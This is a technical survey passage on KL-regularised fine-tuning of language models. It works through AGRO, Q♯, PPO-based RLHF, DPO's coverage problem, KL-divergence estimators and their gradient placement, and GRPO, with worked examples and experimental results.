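Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, use the path equation only for whole completions. Their method, Any-Generation Reward Optimization (AGRO), rests on the fact that, for the optimal policy,

r(x, y) − β·log[ π*(y|x) / p(y|x) ]

is the same for every completion y of a prompt x. Instead of learning this constant, AGRO takes several completions of each prompt and minimises the variance of the quantity across them. If the samples in the two-token tree come from the reference policy, the variance starts at 0.19 and falls to zero at the optimum.

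When the completions come from the current policy, the gradient of this loss, with the samples held fixed, points in the same direction as the ordinary KL-regularised policy gradient. The two gradients differ when the completions come from an older policy or another source. Tang and colleagues show in a small example that using the usual policy gradient and KL penalty on samples from the reference leads to the wrong policy, whereas AGRO reaches the tilted distribution. A KL penalty alone therefore does not make an on-policy algorithm suitable for old data.

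### Q♯: learning values from the reference model's successes

The methods so far train a policy whose values change as it learns. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, avoid a changing target by using the formula for the soft value from KL-control:

V(s) = β·log E_p[ exp(R/β) | s ]

where R is the total reward still to come. For Q(s, a), the average covers only texts that continue with a. Ordinary supervised learning can estimate the distribution of R from the frozen reference model's own completions.

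For a maths problem with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the whole distribution reduces to one number, the probability q(s, a) that the reference model will succeed after adding token a. The formula becomes

Q(s, a) = β·log( 1 + q(s, a)·(exp(1/β) − 1) )

and the optimal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by the quantity inside the logarithm. At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, so the multiplier is nearly proportional to q. A token that leads to success half the time gets about ten times the multiplier of one that leads to success 5% of the time. In the limit of small β, the policy is the reference model conditioned on a correct answer. The estimate of q does not depend on β, so a developer can change the strength of the penalty after training.

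Q♯ trains a small network to predict the distribution of rewards, without changing the large model's weights. To collect data, the large model, guided by this network, writes the beginning of a solution, the reference model finishes it, and a program checks the answer. The beginnings are written with guidance because the network has to be accurate on the kind of text it will be used on. After an update, the procedure repeats with the improved network.

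Controlled decoding (CD), an earlier method, also guides a frozen model, but it uses the reference's average reward in place of the soft value. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which this fails. Going left always earns 0.1, while going right earns 1 with probability 0.05 because the reference usually makes a bad choice later. The average reward is therefore higher for left, but the soft value accounts for a guided model's ability to correct the later choice. If the reference goes each way half the time and β = 0.1, the optimal policy goes right 99.8% of the time, while CD does so only 38% of the time.

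The difference in accuracy is smaller for Llama models with 8 billion parameters guided by a network with 1 billion. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy: reference | CD | Q♯ | KL: CD | KL: Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
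| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯ scored only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points higher than CD, but with less than half the divergence. The same small guide raised the MATH accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 60.6% to 63.1%.

The method works poorly when the reference model rarely succeeds, because the guide then has few successes to learn from. Its formula also holds only when each token leads to a known next state, so in a conversation it would overvalue replies that succeed by luck, as in the earlier gambling example.

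### Comparisons with policy gradients

Of these methods, KLQ has the most direct comparison with PPO. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users' messages. The two methods needed the same computation per update and reached similar rewards at similar divergences, even though the settings had been chosen for PPO. With GPT-4o mini as judge, KLQ's answers won more often than PPO's at every penalty coefficient tested. But each comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, which gives a 50% win rate a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the two methods perform equally well at this model size than that KLQ is better.

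Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on MATH problems. With fresh samples, the full version of AGRO, which also accounts for how the policy changes its own samples, raised test accuracy by about 7 points, compared with about 4 for a KL-regularised policy gradient. These figures average only two runs. When all the data came from the original model, AGRO again did better than the policy gradient, but offline training improved the model less than training on fresh samples did. When they replaced about half of the fresh samples with older ones, the two methods did about equally well. They acknowledge that learning from very old data can still be unstable.

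Policy gradients can fail even on a small planning task. The model is given a graph with several paths leading out from a centre and has to write the path to a given goal. Pre-training teaches it the shortcut of picking a first step at random and then following that path, which works 20% of the time when there are five paths. REINFORCE did no better than the shortcut, while Q♯ and CD came close to 100%. Zhou and colleagues think that the shortcut is hard for a network to unlearn. A separate guide does not have to unlearn it, which may explain the result. However, few practical tasks are built around such a shortcut.

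These experiments do not show that value-based methods match policy gradients at scale. The direct comparisons stop at 8 billion parameters and cover short training runs. The 70-billion-parameter experiment compares a guided model only with the same model unguided, not with one trained by policy gradient. ShiQ and Q-SFT have been compared mainly with other offline methods. They are best suited to tasks where new samples are hard to collect, such as long conversations with people. Reusing old data is much less useful when a model can easily generate and check thousands of answers, as in mathematics.

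## From KL-control to reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF keeps the frozen reference and the KL penalty of *Sequence Tutor*, but it learns the reward from people and replaces Q-learning with PPO. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, made both changes at OpenAI and say where the penalty came from. They use a KL constraint "following" the 2017 and 2019 papers by Jaques and colleagues, to stop the fine-tuned model from drifting too far from the pre-trained one. Their training reward for a completion y is

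R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log[ π(y|x) / p(y|x) ]

The average of R under π is the KL-regularised objective, which equals Jaques and colleagues' objective multiplied by β when γ = 1. Ziegler and colleagues cite the modified Q-learning methods only as related work, so they adopted the objective but not the algorithms.

| | *Sequence Tutor* | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Frozen pre-trained network | Frozen language model (GPT-2, 774 million parameters) |
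| Penalty | β·KL(π‖p) | β·KL(π‖p) |
| Reward | Hand-written rules | Model fitted to people's choices |
| Algorithm | Variants of Q-learning | PPO |
| Discount γ | 0.5 for melodies | 1 |

The reward model is a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single score. To train it, Ziegler and colleagues adapted a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues and asked people to pick the best of four completions. In early trials, people had found it hard to give consistent absolute scores. The predicted probability that a person picks completion i, whose score is r_i, is exp(r_i) divided by the sum of exp(r_j) over all four. For example, if one completion scores 1 and the others score 0, the probability that a person picks the first is 48%.

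Ziegler and colleagues then rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference's own samples, so β is measured in standard deviations of the score. At β = 0.1, if one completion scores one standard deviation higher than another, tilting the reference multiplies its odds over the other by e^10, or about 22,000.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three reasons for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In the style tasks it also defines part of the goal, because people judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. Without the penalty, the model wrote strings of repeated words. A bug once reversed the sign of the reward while training still pulled the model towards natural language. Labellers had instructions to rate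 sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only text of that kind, but it did not produce gibberish.

### One training step

In each PPO training step, the current policy generates a completion for each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores each finished text. The program then runs the frozen reference over the same tokens and subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward at each token. A value network, trained alongside the policy, estimates the return from each position. The token's advantage is the actual return minus this estimate.

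Suppose the policy writes "Great film" and then ends the text, the reward model scores it 1, and β = 0.1. The probabilities and value estimates below are invented for illustration.

| Token | p | π | log(π/p) | Reward minus penalty | Return | Value estimate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.693 | −0.069 | 0.884 | 0.50 | 0.384 |
| "film" | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.223 | 0.022 | 0.953 | 0.70 | 0.253 |
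| End of text | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.693 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.90 | 0.031 |

The log-ratios sum to 1.163 nats, so the penalty subtracts 0.116 from the score of 1, leaving 0.884 for the whole completion. "Film" gets a small bonus because the policy assigns it a lower probability there than the reference does. "Great" has the largest advantage because the value network's estimate is lowest at that point. Implementations usually blend in the value estimates of later positions, using the weight λ described for KLQ. With λ = 0.95, the advantages would be 0.370, 0.251 and 0.031.

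The update makes tokens with positive advantages more probable. For each token, PPO maximises

min[ ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ]

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. With ε = 0.2, a common choice, raising "Great" from 0.20 to 0.24 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch before sampling a new one, and trained on two million completions in total.

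### Steering towards a target divergence

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore fixed a target divergence and adjusted β during training. After each batch, they computed the relative error

e = ( KL(π||p) − target ) / target

limited it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1·e. With a target of 6 nats and a measured divergence of 9, the error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the policy stays too far away, β doubles in about 35 batches. At 6.6 nats, β rises by only 1%, and below the target it falls.

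The controller adjusts β to bring the average divergence over prompts to a chosen target, so the trainer no longer has to guess which β gives that divergence. All prompts still share one β, so the exact solution is the same as under a fixed penalty. The team used targets of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment.

A policy can meet the target without earning the highest possible reward at that divergence. To check for this, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human judges with a sentiment classifier, so that they knew the reward exactly. They estimated the best achievable reward by drawing many continuations from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, PPO was still well short of this estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. The check works only at small divergences, because high-reward samples from the reference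 become too rare at larger ones.

### From style tasks to InstructGPT

With 5,000 human choices, the tuned model's continuations beat the original's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. Summarisation went less well, with the model copying whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles after 60,000 choices. Labellers preferred these copies to summaries written by people, possibly because they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied text. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was probably the main limit.

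Stiennon and colleagues returned to summarisation in the 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. As part of a larger effort to improve the data, they hired a few contractors instead of crowdworkers to compare summaries. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT project extended the method from single tasks to following instructions in general.

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), also reports that human ratings were poor with a penalty coefficient of 0 or 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. This held even though the training also mixed in pre-training data, which is another way to preserve what a model has learned.

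These values do not necessarily suit other projects. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) finds that the best β depends on the reward model. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank. A 70-billion-parameter model allowed a smaller β, which gave better results, presumably because the larger model's scores remained reliable further from the reference. A small β hurt results on AlpacaEval 2 less than on other benchmarks. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2 and also supplied the preferences for the reward models, so optimising harder for the reward also favoured responses that GPT-4 rates highly.

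### Two constraints in PPO

PPO-based RLHF restrains the policy twice: clipping limits each update, while the KL penalty towards the frozen original model changes where training ends up. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two constraints increasingly conflict. As training proceeds, the current policy π_t moves away from the original model p, and they say that the new policy has to stay close to both, which rules out good policies lying further away. They propose penalising both distances in one objective. Splitting the total coefficient β into αβ for the original model and (1 − α)β for the current policy is equivalent to using a single reference proportional to

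p^α · π_t^(1−α)

In a test of helpful dialogue with 1,000 prompts, a language model judge preferred the answers of one such variant to those of standard PPO 59% of the time, and those of another 60% of the time.

The argument overstates what clipping excludes. Because its centre moves with the policy, many small updates can reach a distant policy as long as the KL penalty allows it. The combined reference also weakens the pull towards the original model. If every update is exact, repeating it leads to

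π ∝ p·exp( r/(αβ) )

This is the ordinary tilted distribution with a coefficient of αβ. For instance, at β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the policy converges to the same distribution as it would with a fixed coefficient of 0.05. However, He et al. report more reward at the same divergence, which a smaller coefficient cannot achieve once both methods reach their optimum. Their variants may therefore get closer to the reward-divergence frontier in a limited training run.

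### How different is PPO from soft Q-learning?

Replacing Q-learning with a policy gradient changes less than the names suggest. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, prove that the two can make the same update on average. Their action value is the G function, written in terms of the policy as in KLQ:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + β·log[ π(a|s) / p(a|s) ]

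Take a single decision with reward r(a), and let soft Q-learning minimise half the squared error between Q and r on actions drawn from π. With the sampled actions held fixed, the gradient of this loss is

E_π[ ( β·∇log π + ∇V ) · ( V + β·log(π/p) − r ) ]

The average of ∇log π under π is zero, so V drops out wherever it multiplies that term. What remains is

−β·∇J(π) + ( V − J(π) )·∇V

Descending along the first part improves the KL-regularised objective J, exactly as a policy gradient does. The second part trains V to predict J. Schulman and colleagues extend the calculation to many steps. *A short variational proof of equivalence* gives a shorter argument, which is rigorous for a single decision but heuristic for longer sequences of decisions.

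The result has four conditions:

- The actions must come from the current policy. On older data, the average of ∇log π is generally not zero, and the terms no longer cancel.
- The gradients agree only on average. Their estimates from a finite batch can differ and have different amounts of noise.
- The return must include the KL penalties on later steps as well as the current one. Subtracting the log-ratio from each token's reward, as Ziegler and colleagues do, satisfies this condition.
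- The error in V must have a weight of 1/β relative to the policy gradient.

In experiments on Atari games with β = 0.01, the last condition implied a weight of 100, whereas the usual setting for the policy gradient algorithm was 0.5. Learning was unstable under both methods with the larger weight. Schulman and colleagues then rescaled the gradients to match the usual setting and built a Q-learning algorithm whose learning closely followed that of the policy gradient.

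The theorem covers a plain policy gradient, without PPO's clipping or repeated passes over a batch, but it still helps explain why RLHF could drop Q-learning without losing much. Jaques and colleagues needed an off-policy method because their chatbots learned from recorded conversations. In RLHF, a reward model can score new completions immediately, so the policy can learn from its own samples.

### Direct preference optimisation

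PPO-based RLHF requires a policy, a reference, a reward model and usually a value network, as well as new samples throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, needs only the policy, the reference and a fixed set of comparisons. It starts from the tilted distribution and solves for the reward:

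r(x, y) = β·log[ π*(y|x) / p(y|x) ] + β·log Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is a sum over all possible completions, which no program can compute. But the comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option version of the rule for choosing among four completions, a person prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Both completions answer the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), and it cancels:

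P(y_w preferred) = σ( β·log[ π*(y_w|x) / p(y_w|x) ] − β·log[ π*(y_l|x) / p(y_l|x) ] )

In the two-token tree, where β = 1, the log-ratios of "BA" and "AA" under the optimal policy are 1.723 and −0.277. Each log-ratio equals the sequence's reward minus log Z, which is 0.277, so the difference between them equals the reward difference of 2. From this difference, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer "BA" to "AA" 88% of the time.

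DPO puts the policy being trained in place of π* and minimises the average of −log P over the recorded comparisons. Suppose β = 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer from −20 to −18 and lowered that of the rejected one from −22 to −23. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the predicted probability of the recorded preference is σ(0.3), or 57%, and the loss is 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference, this probability is always 50% and the loss is 0.69.

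The gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred completion and lowers that of the rejected one. Its weight is β times the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong preference, here 0.43, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly with high confidence have little influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

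Writing the reward as a log-ratio doesn't exclude any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can represent. Adding a suitable term that depends only on the prompt turns any reward function into β·log(π/p) for some policy π, and changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Ideally, the reference model should generate the completions being compared. When they come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred completions to reduce the mismatch between the two models.

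### Reading the log-ratio one token at a time

The DPO derivation treats a completion as one action, but the model still produces a log-ratio for each token. *From r to Q* connects these to action values. Rearranged for the optimal policy, the action-value equation behind KLQ reads

β·log[ π*(a|s) / p(a|s) ] = G(s, a) − V(s)

So a token's log-ratio measures its advantage, which is how much better the token is than the value of the position before it. In the two-token tree, the log-ratios for "BA" are 1.157 for B and 0.566 for A. The whole reward of 2 arrives after the second token, but B gets about two-thirds of their sum because it makes the reward reachable. In the sum of the advantages, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the total reward minus V at the start. This recovers the DPO formula for whole completions.

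*From r to Q\** also proves that, for a fixed reference, reward functions and sets of optimal action values correspond one to one. The proof works backwards from the end of the text. After the last place where two reward functions differ, all values are the same under both, so the action values at that place must differ. In the other direction, a set of action values determines the reward, which is the action value minus the value of the next state.

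The theorem cannot establish that a DPO model has credited the right tokens, because it applies to a badly trained model as well as a good one. Every policy that gives positive probability to the same tokens as the reference is optimal for some reward, namely β times its log-ratios to the reference. Comparisons of whole texts provide evidence only about total reward.

The log-ratio may also be an unreliable implicit reward for new text. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one completion changes the implicit reward of another. The change depends partly on the specific tokens in both completions and on the model's predictions at those positions. This suggests that the implicit reward can change with wording even when the meaning stays the same.

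### Do recorded preferences enforce the penalty?

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in DPO because the loss contains the reference model. The main objection to DPO is that a finite set of comparisons does not enforce this constraint, because the loss depends only on the completions in the dataset, while the KL divergence is an average over completions sampled from the policy.

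In the earlier three-outcome example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose the only comparison is one person's preference for B over A, and let β = 1. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.9899 has a DPO loss of 0.004. It almost never produces A, but it also produces B, the preferred answer, far less often than the reference does. Nearly all the probability has moved to C, which nobody judged. The policy's divergence from the reference is 2.92 nats, close to the maximum of 3.00, but the DPO loss has no term that penalises this divergence.

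A larger β doesn't solve the problem, because if everyone who compared a pair chose the same answer, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows without limit. The gap needed for 99% confidence is 4.6/β nats, or 46 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1, so a larger β makes the loss flatten out at a smaller gap but doesn't give it a minimum. A separate reward model can also become overconfident on such data, but the later reinforcement learning stage would still measure divergence on the policy's own samples and so penalise a shift to C directly.

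This problem comes from limited data. If people choose B over A 73% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, and β then determines a finite gap in log-ratios. With enough comparisons linking all the completions that the reference model can produce, the Bradley–Terry model fixes every reward difference, and the tilted distribution is the only minimiser. However, no dataset covers all possible completions of even one prompt.

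Another reply is that real training runs stop long before the loss reaches its limit. The gradient's weight shrinks as the gap in implicit reward grows, falling to 0.7% of β at a gap of 5. A small learning rate and few passes over the data then keep the policy near its starting point. In that case early stopping limits the divergence, and the trainer has to measure the divergence because β does not guarantee that it stays small.

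The most convincing remedy is to collect new comparisons during training. If the policy starts writing C, C appears in the next batch, and a person or a reward model can judge it. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) cites research from 2025 that found advantages for such on-policy versions and a "squeezing effect" in off-policy DPO. The paper also mentions work on likelihood displacement, in which the preferred completion becomes less probable, as B does in the example. Online DPO addresses the gap in coverage but loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

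### Where RLHF and DPO stand now

Recent academic accounts describe RLHF as an established part of post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into a usable product. Tomihari notes its use in deployed systems and lists PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out as the algorithms used in practice. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) replaces the value network with comparisons between several answers to the same prompt. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason, often with a program that checks answers instead of a reward model of human preferences.

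He et al. say that online alignment still relies mainly on PPO, but that PPO's complexity has encouraged simpler policy-gradient methods. DPO has developed into a family of methods, many of which now generate completions during training and get preference labels from people, reward models or other language models. He et al. also regard the penalty for diverging from a fixed reference model as a design choice that suits some tasks and that trainers can omit in others. These accounts draw on published research, so they are weaker evidence about commercial models whose training is undisclosed.

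Theoretical work still presents RLHF and DPO as solutions to the same problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats RLHF as KL-regularised control and derives DPO from the KL-control solution.

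## How the penalty is estimated, reset or left out in current training

Calculating KL(π||p) exactly would mean summing over every possible completion, so trainers estimate it from completions that the policy has sampled, and then turn the estimate into a gradient. Some common ways of doing this apply a different penalty from the intended one, or none at all. Some developers of reasoning models have stopped using the penalty.

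### Estimating the divergence from samples

For a token sampled from the policy, let ρ = p/π, the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. (The ratio in PPO's clipping is a different one, between the new policy and the old.) Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimates of KL(π||p):

k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½·(log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

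k1 is the log-ratio that Ziegler and colleagues subtract from the reward. Its average is exactly right, but it is negative for every token that the policy makes less probable than the reference does, so single values scatter widely. k2 is never negative and scatters less, but its average is only approximately right. k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. The average of ρ under π is Σ π·(p/π) = 1, so this leaves the mean unchanged, and k3 is never negative because log ρ is at most ρ − 1.

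Schulman tested the estimates on two normal distributions with equal variance. The table gives bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true divergence.

| Estimate | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

k3 looks like the best choice here, but its low noise depends on the policy staying near the reference. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and the policy gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The true divergence is 0.685 nats. k1 has a standard deviation of 0.22, while k3 has one of 15.6, because ρ is 500 whenever the second token turns up. k3 is also unbiased only on tokens drawn from the policy whose divergence it measures, as PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* notes. Reusing a batch after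 the policy has changed breaks this condition.

Amini and colleagues propose a Rao–Blackwellised estimate, which replaces the sampled token's log-ratio with its exact average over the vocabulary. The program still has to sample the text before each token.

### A good estimate with the wrong gradient

An accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient. Tang and Munos show this in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The average of an estimate k depends on the policy twice, through the formula for k and through the tokens that the policy samples:

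∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k·∇log π]

Automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step, so putting k in the loss gives only the first term of the gradient. Subtracting k from the reward gives only the second.

For single tokens sampled from the current policy, the three estimates behave quite differently in the loss:

- The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages zero. The penalty adds noise and nothing else.
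- The gradient of k2 is log(π/p)·∇log π. Its average is the gradient of the reverse KL, KL(π||p), although k2 itself is biased.
- The gradient of k3 averages −Σ p·∇log π, which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(p||π). All of this comes from ρ − 1, the term whose only purpose was to reduce noise.

The next table uses this report's first example of KL divergence, in which the reference gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. It lists the average gradient of each penalty with respect to the first token's logit. The correct value for the reverse KL is 0.198, and a positive value means that training pulls the policy back towards the reference.

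| Estimate | In the loss | In the reward | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.198 | −0.101 | 0.097 |
| k3 | 0.400 | −0.202 | 0.198 |

In this example, using k3 in the loss pulls the policy toward the reference twice as strongly as intended. Subtracting k3 from the reward instead pushes the policy away from the reference, because k3 is 2.39 for the second token and only 0.14 for the first. Training then makes the second token even rarer, although the reference would produce it half the time.

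The forward KL also has a different optimum. With λ set so that the probabilities add up to 1, it is

π(y) = β·p(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

In the three-outcome example at β = 1, this policy produces C 65% of the time, against 42% under the tilted distribution. At β = 0.1 it still produces A 2.3% of the time, while the tilted distribution produces it about once in a trillion samples. Tang and Munos call k3 in the loss a bug, and contrast their view with that of a concurrent paper by Zhang and colleagues, which treats it as one design among several. The forward penalty is a reasonable objective, but a trainer who chooses β expecting the tilted distribution will get a different policy.

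### Whole sequences

An early token also affects how much the policy will diverge later. In the two-token tree, the optimal policy diverges from the reference by 0.328 nats after a first token of B and by nothing after A. The full gradient has to charge B for those later nats:

∇KL = E_π[ Σ_t ( Σ_{s≥t} log[ π(a_s|s_s) / p(a_s|s_s) ] ) · ∇log π(a_t|s_t) ]

Here s_s is the text before token a_s. Putting k1 in the reward produces this gradient because each token's return includes the penalties on later tokens. A k2 loss applied token by token omits those penalties, so its gradient matches that of k1 in the reward for a single token but not for a sequence. With k3 in the loss, training uses the forward-KL gradient at each position, averaged over text sampled from the policy. Tang and Munos point out that this average is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole sequences.

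Tang and Munos tested how much this matters with Llama 3.1 models. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar reward at each level of divergence, and k1 in the loss gave the least reward. They suggest that k3 and the correct gradient gave similar results because the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two KL directions nearly agreed.

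In a second test, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to imitate a very different 70-billion-parameter model by minimising only the divergence between them. Using k3 in the loss reduced KL(π||p) only slightly. The correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and the sequence-level gradient reduced it faster still.

### GRPO

GRPO made k3 in the loss a common choice. The algorithm comes from the 2024 DeepSeekMath project, and it works as follows:

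1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a checker or reward model scores them.
2. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation.
3. Every token in an answer gets the result as its advantage.
4. The program applies PPO's clipped objective to each token, subtracts β·k3, and averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers.

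*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes the advantage as the only difference from PPO. But PPO as used in RLHF also puts the penalty in a different place, inside the reward, as Yuan and Xie (2026) explain in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*. *SeRL* (2025) lists REINFORCE leave-one-out and REINFORCE++ as algorithms that put the k1 KL estimate in the reward.

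If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and only the penalty contributes to the gradient for that prompt.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the weight on each token's gradient at the start of an update as the advantage plus β(ρ − 1), where ρ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. With β = 0.04, the value in the GRPO baseline of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the penalty contributes −0.036 for a token that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference, and +0.36 for one that is a tenth as probable. The k2 estimator would give −0.092 and +0.092. GRPO's penalty therefore does little to restrain tokens that training promotes, since the downward push can never exceed β. It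 strongly protects tokens that training is suppressing, but only when the policy still samples them.

### Comparing the placements

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both positions. They used REINFORCE leave-one-out to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems, with fresh samples, five answers per prompt and β between 0.05 and 1. They tested the models on two mathematics sets and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

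k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, as the wrong-way gradient above would predict. k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and the stable ones performed like runs with no penalty. The other two placements trained stably, and k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was:

| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
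|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

One model gained more outside the training subject and the other gained more inside it, so the experiment does not show that correct gradients especially help generalisation. In a further Qwen test at β = 0.1, putting k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat putting it in the loss alone.

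However, the same β can restrain the policy by different amounts. Under both stable placements, lower values of β gave higher accuracy, so k1 may have done better partly because it restrained the policy less. Consistent with this, the models trained with k3 in the loss had a lower forward KL from the base model and kept more entropy. Shah and colleagues say these measurements do not directly explain the gap. Comparing accuracy at equal divergence, as Tang and Munos did with reward, would be a better test.

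*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid estimate with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2. Since only the gradient changes the model, training with it is the same as putting k2 in the loss, and k3 only makes the logged KL more accurate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends k1 in the reward, based on the earlier studies. It also recommends that researchers report the estimate, where they put it and how they average the loss, because TRL, veRL and Open-R1 have different defaults and the same recipe gives different results in each.

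### Reasoning training without a penalty

The disagreement is sharpest over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. DAPO, an open-source training system that Yu and colleagues released in 2025, leaves out the penalty. Shah and colleagues summarise the reasons for this as letting the model explore far from its starting point and using less memory. A frozen 7-billion-parameter reference model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. DAPO's supporters also argue that long chains of reasoning move a model away from its starting point, so the penalty opposes the change that training is meant to produce.

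Some of Shah and colleagues' own results support this position. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty did best.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, add that a per-token penalty falls mostly on long stretches of reasoning and hardly at all on the short decision to stop or try again. This claim accounts for the number of terms in the penalty but not their size. The penalty is zero on even a long passage if the policy gives each token the same probability as the reference does.

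Other experiments favour a penalty for at least part of the run. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries, once without a penalty and once with β = 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. The run with the penalty had 2.09% higher accuracy when the model always chose its most probable token. Its entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20, compared with 0.10 without a penalty, and it kept improving past step 100 while the other run stalled. These results support an early penalty more than a permanent one.

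In *Target Policy Optimization*, small models trained from scratch with GRPO got worse over time when there was no KL penalty (β = 0) and rewards were rare and came only at the end. The penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the batch, so it stabilised the reuse of samples but did not preserve anything from pre-training.

Published practice also varies. DeepSeek-R1, which popularised this kind of training, used GRPO with k3 in the loss. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets β to zero and cites DAPO as a precedent. According to Shah and colleagues, the open training library Prime-RL appears to have removed its KL loss.

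### Moving the reference

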